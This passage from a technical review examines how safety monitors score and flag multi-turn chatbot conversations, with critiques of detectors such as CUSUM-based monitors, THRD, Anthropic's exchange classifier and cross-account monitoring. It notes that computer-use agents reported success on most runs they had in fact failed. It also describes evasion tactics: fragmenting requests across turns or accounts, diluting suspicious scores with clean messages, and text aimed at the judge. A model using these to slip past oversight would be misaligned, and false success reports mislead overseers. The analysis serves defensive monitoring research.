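CUSUM made the system slower to raise an alarm, which reduced false positives but also recall. The false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to 19 percent with CUSUM and 20 percent without it, so a stricter threshold alone might have had a similar effect. The last row is also hard to interpret, because removing the simulations takes away one way of raising an alarm and should not increase false positives. The thresholds or the risk scores must have changed as well.

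Subtracting the harmless average itself also causes a problem, because the total then has no tendency to fall in a harmless conversation. In LONE ALARM, if the average harmless score is 0.1, the dark question adds 3.58 and the five calm messages after it leave the total unchanged. With noisy scores, the total would tend to rise as the conversation got longer. The test conversations averaged about five turns, too few to show this.

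### Limits that hold at every turn

As with the maximum rule, each new message is another chance for a false alarm. A test is *valid at every stopping time* if its false-positive rate stays at or below a chosen α no matter how long the conversation lasts or when someone checks the result.

The combined likelihood ratio Mₜ has this property if the system flags when it reaches 1/α. Let p(x) be the probability of a message x in a harmful conversation and q(x) its probability in a harmless one, given the earlier messages. In a harmless conversation, the average of the next ratio is

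Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1.

So Mₜ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. A gambler who plans to stop at $100 can't have more than $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100. In general, the probability that Mₜ ever reaches 1/α in a harmless conversation is at most α, a result called *Ville's inequality*. For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the limit is 100, and four messages, each with a ratio of 4, are enough to pass it.

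CUSUM doesn't offer this protection. Its total keeps returning to zero, so every harmless stretch is a new chance to reach the limit. With noisy scores, a false alarm becomes practically certain in a long enough conversation. The likelihood-ratio test also loses its guarantee when the probabilities are estimates, as they always are in practice.

Sadhuka and colleagues therefore offer another way to set the limit, which works for any running score. The developer takes a set of runs known to be good, records the highest score each one reaches, and chooses a limit that few of them exceed. For chats, the runs would be harmless conversations. By Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, the developer needs at least 299 of them to be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is at most 1 percent, and at least 2,995 for a rate of at most 0.1 percent. The guarantee holds only if future harmless conversations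 resemble the ones in the set.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared this approach with a simpler one that doesn't add up evidence. Their monitor uses the maximum rule, raising an alarm the first time a safety score crosses a single threshold. They set the threshold using labeled examples so that false alarms stay below a target. One test used conversations in which people had tried to get a model to misbehave. At each turn, the guard model Llama Guard scored the whole conversation so far.

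All the monitors kept false alarms below their targets in that test. The version of E-valuator with a calibrated limit caught more harmful conversations than any other method, but the single threshold raised its alarms earlier. No method caught 80 percent of the harmful conversations. On a set of single exchanges scored token by token, the single threshold caught the most. In one experiment, on a weak model's solutions to math problems, the version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm target when that was set at 5 or 10 percent.

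Adding up the scores probably helped so little because Llama Guard's input at each turn already included the earlier turns. The score at turn 5 includes the evidence from turns 1 to 4, so adding the five scores would count the early evidence several times. Summing makes more sense when each score covers only one message.

The false-alarm rates in that test are also a poor guide to the rates for ordinary users. Schirmer and colleagues labeled each conversation by whether the attack succeeded, so the "safe" conversations were mostly failed attacks. An operator would have to set the threshold again using real harmless chats.

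*CURA*, a monitor for agents that operate a computer, uses CUSUM with a calibrated limit. At each step, it combines six signs of trouble, such as unusually long output or phrases like "going in circles", and adds the result to a CUSUM total. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) set the limit using only successful runs. They tested the monitor on 361 desktop tasks, of which the agent failed 71. In nearly all of the failed runs, the agent reported success at the end.

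| Permitted false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

The researchers also split the successful runs into training, calibration and test sets 200 times. They set the limit on the false-alarm rate at 10 percent. The rate on unseen runs exceeded that limit in 4.5 percent of the splits, within the 5 percent that the method allows. In this setup, the monitor caught 41 percent of failures, compared with 34 percent for a CUSUM of output length alone.

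The guarantee covers only false alarms. CURA caught 61 percent of failures on tasks involving several applications, where runs tended to be long, but none of the five failures in document editing and media playback, which mostly ended quickly and without visible trouble. Those five failures are equivalent to LATE ALARM, because there was little evidence to add up. The false-alarm rate tripled when the researchers applied the monitor to an agent with a stronger planning model, so an operator who changes the model has to calibrate again. Kumar and colleagues also make no claim about agents that try to evade the monitor, but an operator who uses such a method against misuse faces users who try to evade it.

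*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) instead guarantees how often attacks are stopped. The developer collects attack conversations, marks where each first turns harmful, and chooses the most lenient threshold that stops enough of them in time. A new attack is then guaranteed to have at least a chosen chance, such as 95 percent, of being stopped before the user sees anything harmful. The turns may depend on each other in any way, but the new attack must come from the same population as the collected ones.

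That assumption may be realistic for testers hired at random, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but much less so for attackers who learn how the deployed system reacts and change their approach. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. How many harmless users a system stops depends on how well the underlying score separates them from attackers.

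### Corll's peak-plus-accumulation formula

These methods need labeled conversations to set their limits. Corll's *Peak + Accumulation* is a fixed formula that software can calculate in microseconds without a language model. It compares user messages with lists of suspicious phrasings, each with a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, and calculates

score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages that match + 0.15 × (number of different lists matched − 1) + bonuses.

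The formula adds a bonus of 0.2 if the scores have risen over at least three turns in a row, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It caps the total at 1, and the system blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

If the 0.1s in the five examples count as clean messages with a score of 0, the formula flags PERSISTENT at turn 2 with 0.95. On the other four, it gives the same results as the maximum rule, including the false alarm for the novelist.

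Corll reports recall of 90.8 percent (534 of 588 attacks) and a false-positive rate of 1.20 percent (121 of 10,066 harmless conversations). The harmless conversations are mostly real, but the attacks are synthetic. Nine are handwritten, and Corll assembled the other 579 from sentences in a collection of jailbreak prompts, choosing sentences that fit the same categories as the detector's lists. Recall here therefore measures how well the formula combines matches when the attacker uses the expected phrasings.

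Recall was 0 percent on two other datasets, in which the attacks use innocuous language. Corll left these datasets out of the main results as a different problem that phrase lists can't solve. That fairly describes the method's limits, but operators face those attacks too.

The attacks' uniformity also shows in the tuning results. Raising the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77.4 to 89.8 percent, because the attacks that matched a list with weight 0.3 on every turn all crossed the threshold together. Real attacks are unlikely to be so uniform. Corll says the final test used separate data from the tuning, but the reported counts for both are 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, so the data may overlap.

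The formula's persistence term depends on the share of messages that match, so it doesn't really accumulate evidence, and clean messages lower it as they would lower an average. An attack that matches only one list with weight 0.3 has to match on at least eight ninths of its turns to reach 0.7, so one clean message in eight is enough to keep it below that score. Corll attributes all 54 missed attacks to match shares that were too low, including 15 in which harmless opening turns lowered the share.

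The match share also makes short conversations look persistent. A single message scoring 0.5 would have a match share of 100 percent and a total of 0.95. The software avoids this by leaving one-message conversations to a separate filter. But it does score conversations with two user messages, and if one of them scores 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.45 × 1/2 = 0.725, which is enough for a block. If ten messages out of 23 score 0.5, the total is only 0.696, and the request goes through.

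So a single odd phrase in a two-message chat counts for more than ten odd phrases in a longer one. This problem would hardly show up in the test, because Corll selected real harmless conversations with at least three user messages, and the conversations built around a single suspicious message had four or five. In live use, every longer conversation also has only two messages at some point.

The bonus for repetition can also cause false alarms. At 0.7, it equals the threshold, though Corll describes it as close to the threshold. Someone who sends four long, nearly identical messages, such as a student resubmitting a paragraph after small edits, would be blocked without matching any suspicious phrase.

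Counting matches instead of taking their share would stop the dilution. If every match after the first added 0.1, an attack with messages scoring 0.5 would reach the threshold at its third match, however many clean messages came in between. But a count never goes down, so harmless users in very long conversations would eventually reach the threshold through chance matches. CUSUM is a compromise between a count and a share, since clean messages lower its total by a fixed amount.

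### Adding a judgment of the history

*THRD*, the defense by Ma and colleagues that refuses everything after its first refusal, adds a model's judgment of the conversation to the score for the newest message. A language model rates the newest message R from 1 to 5, and the risk is

F = R + [1 − (R − 1)/4] × H.

H is a single number that combines two judgments from the previous turn: whether the whole conversation looked malicious, and whether the assistant's last reply might have helped with something harmful. The history counts fully when the newest message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when it looks as bad as possible (R = 5), because that message alone is enough reason to refuse.

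The system also adds a penalty when the risk rises over three turns. The paper's formula treats equal scores as a rise, so a conversation with constant low risk would get the penalty too.

H doesn't grow with each suspicious turn, because the formula uses only the latest judgments. The language model combines evidence across turns when it reads the history. This avoids counting the novelist's subject repeatedly, but the result depends on how well the model judges the conversation.

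Ma and colleagues compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defenses designed for single messages, which they applied separately at each turn. The table shows how often two automated attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on one set of harmful requests.

| Defense | X-Teaming attack | Tempest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.3% |
| PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% |
| SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% |

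Checking each turn separately worked almost as well as THRD against Tempest. Using the conversation history made a large difference only against X-Teaming, in which several models plan the attack together. On harmless questions chosen to look dangerous, THRD raised Qwen's rate of wrongful refusals from 9.6 to 12.4 percent. Ma and colleagues traced most of these refusals to the newest message's rating, which reacted to words such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

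THRD first refused more than 70 percent of the attacks at turn 2 or later. The researchers also argue from this that adding up evidence is necessary, but the figure doesn't establish that, because an attack may begin with an innocent message and make an openly harmful request later. A check of single messages would catch that request.

### Evidence across conversations and accounts

If an attacker puts each piece of a task in a separate conversation, a total kept within one conversation can't reveal the attack. The operator has to add up evidence across conversations, and across accounts if the attacker uses several.

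In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that adds up evidence across requests to coding agents. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then groups the request with similar ones from any account and keeps the most suspicious examples in each group. When the highest few scores in a group add up to more than a set limit, and enough of them are individually suspicious, a language model reads those examples together and decides whether to refuse the newest request. A high score on the newest request alone can also trigger this review.

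Adding only the highest scores has advantages within a single conversation too. The three highest scores add up to 1.5 in PERSISTENT, 1.0 in LONE ALARM and LATE ALARM, and 0.3 in ORDINARY and FRAGMENTED. A limit of 1.2 would flag only PERSISTENT, at turn 3. Harmless messages can't lower this sum, and a hundred messages scoring 0.1 still give only 0.3. But high scores don't expire, so three chance errors would be enough to flag a very long conversation.

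The researchers split each simulated cyberattack among several accounts and hid the attacks in a large amount of harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and defined the false-positive rate as the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
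|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Combining evidence caught more attacks at similar false-positive rates. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the cross-account monitor could also reach 85 percent recall with 4.3 percent false positives, compared with 9 percent for the ordinary monitor. About 99 percent of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor, because the language model reviewed only the rare suspicious groups.

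Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. With more traffic, more harmless requests resemble any given attack, and some will score high by chance.

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then tried to defeat it for two months. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighboring groups, so neither group had enough evidence to trigger a review. The researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several related groups. Ambiguous examples also stayed in the groups too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious examples.

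The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack in new sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early, then leveled off.

Removing duplicates also matters because similar requests from different accounts are not always independent evidence. Thirty students with the same security assignment will send thirty similar requests, just as the novelist sends many messages about one poisoning. The monitor detects exact copies but not rewordings, so the reviewing model has to recognize that the requests are coursework. If it doesn't, it may refuse a student's request partly because of what other people wrote.

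## Having a model judge the whole conversation

No rule that uses only message scores can separate FRAGMENTED from ORDINARY, because the filter loses the difference between them when it reduces each message to a number.

Suppose every harmful conversation in a test has a harmless counterpart with identical scores. A system that uses only the scores will flag both or neither, whatever its rule and threshold. Its recall therefore equals its false-positive rate, and it does no better than flagging conversations at random. To do better, a system has to use the text, and the most direct way is to have a model read the whole conversation.

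### What identical scores prove

Mishra and colleagues define a broader class of cases, which they call *conversational risk accumulation*. Let t₁ to tₙ be the turns of a harmful conversation, each made up of a user message and the reply. Let g(tᵢ) be the risk score of one turn by itself, with threshold τ. Let G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) be a score for the same turn that takes the earlier turns into account, with threshold θ. Risk has accumulated if

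max g(tᵢ) < τ, but max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ for some G.

In words, every turn passes when judged alone, yet a scorer that sees the history detects the harm.

The second condition is too easy to meet as written, because a G that scores every turn as 1 would satisfy it. The definition needs a limit on how often G reaches θ in harmless conversations. The definition also covers cases that can be caught without reading the text. With τ at 0.7, PERSISTENT meets the definition, but CUSUM catches it from the scores alone. FRAGMENTED is a stronger example, since catching it requires reading the text.

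The argument shows that reading the text can help, but a particular judge may still fail to see how the pieces fit together. No judge can tell a chemistry student from an attacker if both send exactly the same messages and get the same replies.

### Ways to show a model the history

A *prompted judge* is a language model that receives the transcript and an instruction to assess it. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model. *TRACE* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3, a guard model that, according to the study, originally scored single messages. After each reply, the guard receives the whole conversation and an instruction to consider how the user's requests are changing and what they are leading to. If it flags the reply, the system substitutes a generic refusal. Under the instruction, the guard should treat a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation is steering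 toward harm. This could catch FRAGMENTED, but it could also make the guard flag a student whose questions are becoming more advanced.

A trained guard model learns what to flag from labeled examples. It can be much smaller than a general-purpose model, but it may do poorly on conversations unlike its training data.

Another approach uses two networks. The first turns each message into a list of several hundred numbers, and the second processes these lists in order. Unlike a single risk score, such a list can preserve what the message was about, so the second network can learn which messages are dangerous in combination.

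A classifier can also judge each reply together with the conversation before it. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, trained such a classifier on pairs of examples. In each pair, the unsafe example is a conversation up to and including its first unsafe reply, and the safe example is the same conversation ending one exchange earlier. The two share a general topic and an opening, so the classifier can't use either to distinguish them.

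A classifier that judges every reply still needs a rule for combining its judgments. If one flagged reply is enough to flag the conversation, false alarms accumulate with length, as they do under the maximum rule. Seeing the context should make each false alarm less likely, but it doesn't stop them from accumulating.

### Reading a reply together with its request

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports two weaknesses in this design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text. Others obtained replies that looked harmless when read without the request. Anthropic therefore tested an *exchange classifier*, which checks the input and then, as the model writes its reply, keeps checking the reply in the context of the input.

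Testers tried to break both systems by getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it made the system answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

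These counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among all the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The two systems also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the earlier system. Anthropic doubts that this mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The earlier output classifier was also a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so part of the gain may come from using a more capable model to check replies. Extra training can't explain the gain, because Anthropic used its standard input classifier as the exchange classifier without changing how it was trained.

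Other results support this. On real traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038 percent of queries and the earlier system 0.073 percent, so the better protection didn't come from refusing more. Testers later tried two more systems that also judged replies in context, and found 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to one and 1 vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the other, although Anthropic had by then updated the classifiers and changed the test questions and rewards.

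This is good evidence for reading a reply together with its request, but weaker evidence for reading a long history, because the figures combine all attacks and don't show how much the earlier turns contributed.

### A detector built from turn summaries

Hu and colleagues tested longer conversations directly. Their detector first processes each turn separately, up to 256 tokens, and produces a 768-number summary of the turn and a representation of each token. A second network then takes the summaries of up to 24 turns, each marked with its position and speaker. It compares the summaries with one another and can also use the token representations from any turn before it estimates the probability of a jailbreak.

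Reading the turns separately saves a lot of computation. A standard model that reads 24 turns of 256 tokens as one text compares all 6,144 tokens with one another, which takes about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Comparing tokens only within each turn takes about 1.6 million. The second network adds relatively little computation because it works mostly with the 24 summaries.

The table shows results on 14,038 conversations. The last three rows are versions of the detector with parts removed.

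| System | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Detector that can't look back at words | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Detector that can't compare turn summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

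Comparing turns with one another mainly helps the detector catch attacks, and looking back at the words mainly prevents false alarms. Hu and colleagues suggest that without access to the words, the detector mistakes the structure of harmless instructional conversations for escalation.

The plain average in the last row does almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7, catching slightly fewer attacks but flagging fewer harmless conversations. Averaging turn summaries is a crude way to judge a conversation, so much of the full detector's lead over Claude probably comes from its training on 98,626 labeled conversations rather than from how it combines turns. Comparing the full detector with the average is a fairer test of its design, because both use the same kind of turn encoder.

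The training data also resembles the test. Hu and colleagues generated 3,211 (55 percent) of the test's 5,856 attack conversations themselves, and several of the generated attack types appear in the training set. They removed test conversations that shared exact openings, endings or certain user messages with the training data, but a test conversation can still follow the same pattern as a training conversation in different words. Claude had no such training and had to apply its own definition of a jailbreak to a test that mixes several.

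All the authors work at Zscaler, which sells security services, so they have a commercial interest in showing that a specialized detector beats a general-purpose model. The test supports using a small trained detector for familiar kinds of attack, but it doesn't establish that the detector would beat Claude on unfamiliar ones.

### Near-perfect scores on synthetic conversations

Mishra and colleagues built a test from 600 harmful and 600 harmless conversations, each with eight user turns. Each harmful conversation has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. There are three types of attack: fragmented requests, gradual pressure on the assistant to comply, and harmless-looking facts that together expose someone's private information.

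Their measure is *AUROC*, the technical name for the ranking score in earlier comparisons. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means that the detector tends to rank harmless conversations as more dangerous. AUROC doesn't measure whether the threshold is any good. One detector in the study had a perfect AUROC of 1 but flagged every harmless conversation at its chosen threshold.

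The study's own detector, CRA-Net, is a small network that takes eight numbers per turn as input, including how far the topic has moved and whether the assistant is refusing less often. The reworded test uses paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini. The study tested the two guard models on a larger version of that test, with five attack types.

| Detector | Synthetic test | Reworded synthetic test | CoSafe attacks and real chats |
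|---|---|---|---|
| Highest topic-drift score of any turn | 0.553 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | Not tested |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B, reading the transcript | Not tested | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, reading the transcript | Not tested | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The scores in the first row measure how far each turn has moved from the opening topic, not how risky it is, so the row doesn't show that the maximum rule fails on risk scores. The study doesn't test the highest score from an ordinary guard model that sees one turn at a time, which would be the natural comparison for a guard that sees the whole conversation.

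The overall figure of 0.553 also combines opposite results. On the original test, topic drift alone had an AUROC of 0.992 for fragmented requests, 1.000 for gradual pressure and 0.000 for the privacy attacks. Real conversations would rarely separate this cleanly in either direction, so the templates behind the test probably left regular patterns in the conversations. If topic drift is enough to recognize the fragmented requests, a detector doesn't need to understand how the pieces fit together. GPT-4o-mini's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it could recognize FRAGMENTED.

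CRA-Net's performance also depended on the wording and type of the attacks. Its AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829 when paraphrases replaced the original templates. Mishra and colleagues also trained it on four attack types at a time and tested it on the fifth. It scored 1.000 when the omitted type was gradual pressure, but only 0.339 when it was fragmented requests. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector trained on known attacks will recognize a new kind.

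### What the fall in Llama Guard's score means

The last column of the table compares 750 attacks from CoSafe with 222 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. All have three user turns. Llama Guard's score drops from 0.996 on synthetic conversations to 0.695 here, which shows that a near-perfect score on synthetic conversations may not carry over to other data.

The CoSafe attacks are mostly synthetic, although Mishra and colleagues describe them as human-authored. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CoSafe*, had GPT-4 expand 1,400 existing single prompts into conversations, and edited by hand only where GPT-4's safety mechanisms interfered. The test therefore measures transfer from one kind of synthetic attack to another, with real chats as the harmless examples.

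The two classes also come from different sources, so a detector could do well by recognizing GPT-4's style. That may have helped Qwen3Guard reach 0.997. Llama Guard could have scored low because the assistant refused in many of the conversations. When Yu and colleagues tested their attacks on five models, the models gave harmful answers to between 11 and 54 percent of the final questions. A guard that looks for harmful replies would be right to call a conversation safe if the assistant refused, even though the test labels it as an attack.

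CRA-Net ranked conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.919, but at the threshold chosen on synthetic data it caught only 20.7 percent of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8 percent. An operator would have to reset the threshold using conversations from the actual service.

The thresholds reported for Qwen3Guard are also suspect. The study lists a false-positive rate of 100 percent at 90 percent recall. If no threshold could do better than that, the AUROC could be at most 0.95, not 0.997. Either one of the figures is wrong or the threshold is a very poor one.

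### Length as a shortcut

Mishra and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on the full CoSafe collection, where turn count alone separates the two classes perfectly. GPT-4o-mini judged the transcripts with an AUROC of only 0.659. One reason is that many of the short conversations labeled negative are direct attacks, so recognizing them as harmful lowers a judge's score.

Mishra and colleagues combined three of their signals in a weighted sum, which had an AUROC of 0.9999 on the same collection. They then compared the same attacks with harmless three-turn chats, so that length no longer helped to tell them apart, and the AUROC fell to 0.083. The harmless chats wandered between topics more than the attacks did, which raised their scores. With the threshold from the original collection, the weighted sum flagged all 120 harmless chats in one sample.

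Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, found that removing turn count from the data isn't enough. They represented each message as a point in a space of meanings and measured each conversation's path through that space. They then used these measurements to try to predict which of 7,525 automated attacks succeeded.

The attack program stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran for the full eight turns. The AUROC was 0.991 with or without turn count, because the length of the path carried almost the same information. When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

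They estimate how much of the original result came from length by assuming normal distributions. An AUROC of A then corresponds to a separation d between the classes, measured in standard deviations, where

A = Φ(d/√2)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The values 0.991 and 0.70 give separations of 3.35 and 0.74. If length and the shape of the path contribute independently, their squared separations add up, so length accounts for 1 − 0.74²/3.35², or about 95 percent. This is a rough figure, since the shorter test used only 2,926 of the conversations.

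Attacks are the longer conversations in CoSafe, but successful attacks are the shorter ones in this experiment, so a detector that learned to use length on one dataset would do badly on the other. The experiment also compares successful attacks with failed ones, not with harmless conversations, so a guard that correctly flagged every attempt would have an AUROC of 0.5.

To avoid this confound, researchers can match the number of turns in both classes, report how well turn count alone separates them, and check whether the total amount of text differs. Hu and colleagues included 278 long harmless conversations for this reason, but they don't report a result for turn count alone. They found that the detector gave late turns up to 16 times as much attention in jailbreaks as in safe conversations, and they interpret this as a sign that it learned to detect escalation. If fewer of the safe conversations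 were long enough to have late turns, the difference in length could produce part of this pattern.

### The cost of rereading

A judge that rereads the conversation after every message processes much more text than a filter that scores each message once. For n messages of m tokens each, the judge reads

m × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total, and the filter reads m × n. With 50 messages of 100 tokens, that is 127,500 tokens compared with 5,000. A system can avoid much of the repeated work by storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already read.

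Mishra and colleagues consider a prompted judge too expensive to deploy even at moderate scale, although they estimate that GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.0003 per session, or $300 for a million sessions. Judging all eight turns of each session would cost at most eight times as much. Their other objections are stronger. Each judgment takes one to three seconds, and the operator has to send private conversations to another company.

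A guard model on the operator's own hardware avoids both problems. Llama Guard 3-1B took 84 milliseconds to read an eight-turn transcript. CRA-Net took only 0.2 milliseconds to run, but calculating most of the signals it uses took 73 milliseconds per turn, so it was hardly faster overall. Operators can also run the expensive judge only on suspicious cases. Anthropic did this with its exchange classifier and made other improvements, which together cut computing costs about 40-fold.

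Another way to reduce computation is to compress the conversation first. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, keeps only the user's messages, puts them in a list, and trains a guard model to judge the list as one text. For one of the guards, this reduced the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173. Kim tested three list formats on 2,037 multi-turn jailbreaks. The table gives average recall over three training runs.

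| Guard model | Full conversation | List with hyphens | Numbered list | List written as Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim emphasizes the gain for Qwen3Guard with hyphens, but this was the only one of nine combinations in which compression helped. Replacing the hyphens with numbers cut Qwen3Guard's recall on the same messages by 60 points. Its baseline is also odd, because all three training runs gave exactly 54.9 percent, while LlamaGuard's runs ranged from 65.8 to 91.5 percent.

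The main test measures only recall, so a guard that flagged every conversation would get a perfect score. Kim measured false alarms on a smaller test, where LlamaGuard with the hyphenated list caught 98.0 percent of attacks and flagged 1.1 percent of harmless conversations. But that 1.1 percent is one false alarm among only 93 harmless conversations, and the same method caught just 24 percent of attacks on the larger test.

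Compression also removes the assistant's replies, which Kim acknowledges can reveal when a model is beginning to comply. The list might still be enough to recognize FRAGMENTED, since the pieces are in the user's messages. But it doesn't show whether the assistant answered or refused, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether harm occurred.

### Unexplained and inconsistent verdicts

Under the maximum rule, an operator can point to the message that caused a flag. A model that judges the whole conversation may return only an overall verdict, which is hard for a user to appeal and for a reviewer to check.

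An operator can ask the judge to name the turns that influenced its verdict. *CompanionSafe* used such citations to locate the first unsafe reply in each training conversation. But a language model's explanation of what caused its verdict isn't always accurate. One test is to remove the cited turns and judge the conversation again. If the verdict stays the same, those turns can't have been the whole reason. Mishra and colleagues instead suggest recording which of their three signals rose and when. This record accurately reports the calculation, but a reviewer still has to find out whether a change of topic had anything to do with harm.

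Verdicts can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the conversation. In Kim's study, three training runs of Nemotron on the hyphenated list, differing only in random seed, caught 42.6, 70.0 and 90.1 percent of the same attacks. An operator can keep using one tested version, but has to test again after retraining.

The wording of the question also matters. Hu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B judge each conversation three times, focusing once on the user's intent, once on the possible harm and once on known attack patterns. Flagging a conversation on any positive answer gave 47.1 percent recall and a 5.8 percent false-positive rate. Requiring two positive answers lowered recall to 37.0 percent and the false-positive rate to 3.2 percent. An operator who asks several questions therefore still needs an aggregation rule to combine the answers.

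### Details lost in long conversations

A model given a whole conversation can still miss the part that matters. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of player chat on the gaming platform, divided the messages into blocks of 50 lines, partly because language models tend to make less use of information in the middle of a long text. The researchers still wanted enough context to judge each message, since the same words can be harmless in one conversation and part of grooming in another.

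Dividing the text can separate pieces of evidence that belong together. If the block boundaries fall at random, two messages 20 lines apart end up in different blocks 40 percent of the time. An operator can start a new, overlapping block every 25 lines, so that any two messages up to 25 lines apart appear together in at least one block. This doubles the text the model reads, and it doesn't help with evidence hundreds of lines apart.

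Hu and colleagues' detector keeps only the most recent 24 turns and at most 256 tokens from each, although their test conversations have up to 102 turns. It therefore misses a dangerous answer from 30 turns ago, or a request that comes after several pages of pasted text in the same message. For earlier findings to affect later decisions, the operator needs to record them separately.

More conversation history can make a detector worse, as Sheta, Deuja and colleagues found with Llama 3.1. A detector needs training or testing on conversations as long as those it will judge, and the tests should vary whether the evidence comes early, in the middle or late.

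### Text aimed at the judge

A judge model reads text that the user wrote, so the user can try to influence its verdict. Filters that score one message at a time have the same weakness, but a misleading message affects only its own score. When one model judges the whole conversation, that message can also change how the model interprets the rest of the conversation.

*TRACE* places a marker before the transcript to help the guard distinguish the conversation it should judge from its own instructions. The marker can't guarantee that the guard will ignore instructions inside the transcript. Kim didn't test Defensive M2S against attackers who know how the compression works, so its recall figures may be higher than a public system would achieve.

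Combining a judge with a different kind of detector gives better protection. Anthropic tested this on the exchanges it had used to evaluate smoothing. A probe of the protected model's activations and a separate classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe's and classifier's outputs let through fewer attacks than using either alone, probably because fewer attacks evaded both.

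Determined experts can get past even a judge that sees the full exchange. Testers in Anthropic's reward program found no attack that worked for all eight questions on an intermediate version of its system, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

An operator can also keep the single-message rule for the few categories in which one message is enough, without letting the judge overrule it. A user who persuades the judge that LATE ALARM is a novel would then still trigger a flag if the last message falls into one of those categories. The judge would handle cases like FRAGMENTED, which the single-message rule can't detect. The combined false-positive rate is at least as high as that of either check alone, so the operator has to measure the two together.

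## When in the conversation the flag should fall

A system can correctly flag a harmful conversation but do so at the wrong time. If it flags the conversation before the user has asked for anything harmful, it punishes them for something they might never do. If it flags the conversation after the assistant has given dangerous instructions, it is too late to withhold them. Recall doesn't measure either problem, because it counts a harmful conversation as caught wherever the flag falls.

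### First flags and time to detection

The *first flag* is the earliest turn at which the conversation score reaches the threshold. *Time to detection* is the delay between the onset of harm and the first flag. *Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark of simulated users who enter a risk state at a known point, measures this delay in days. In a chat, an operator would count turns instead.

Suppose the assistant in PERSISTENT refuses the first three messages and complies with the fourth. With the settings from earlier sections, the maximum rule with a threshold of 0.5 flags the conversation at turn 1, the moving average at turn 3 and CUSUM at turn 5. CUSUM is one turn too late to stop the harmful reply. The other two flag the conversation in time, though the maximum rule does so because of a single message with a middling score.

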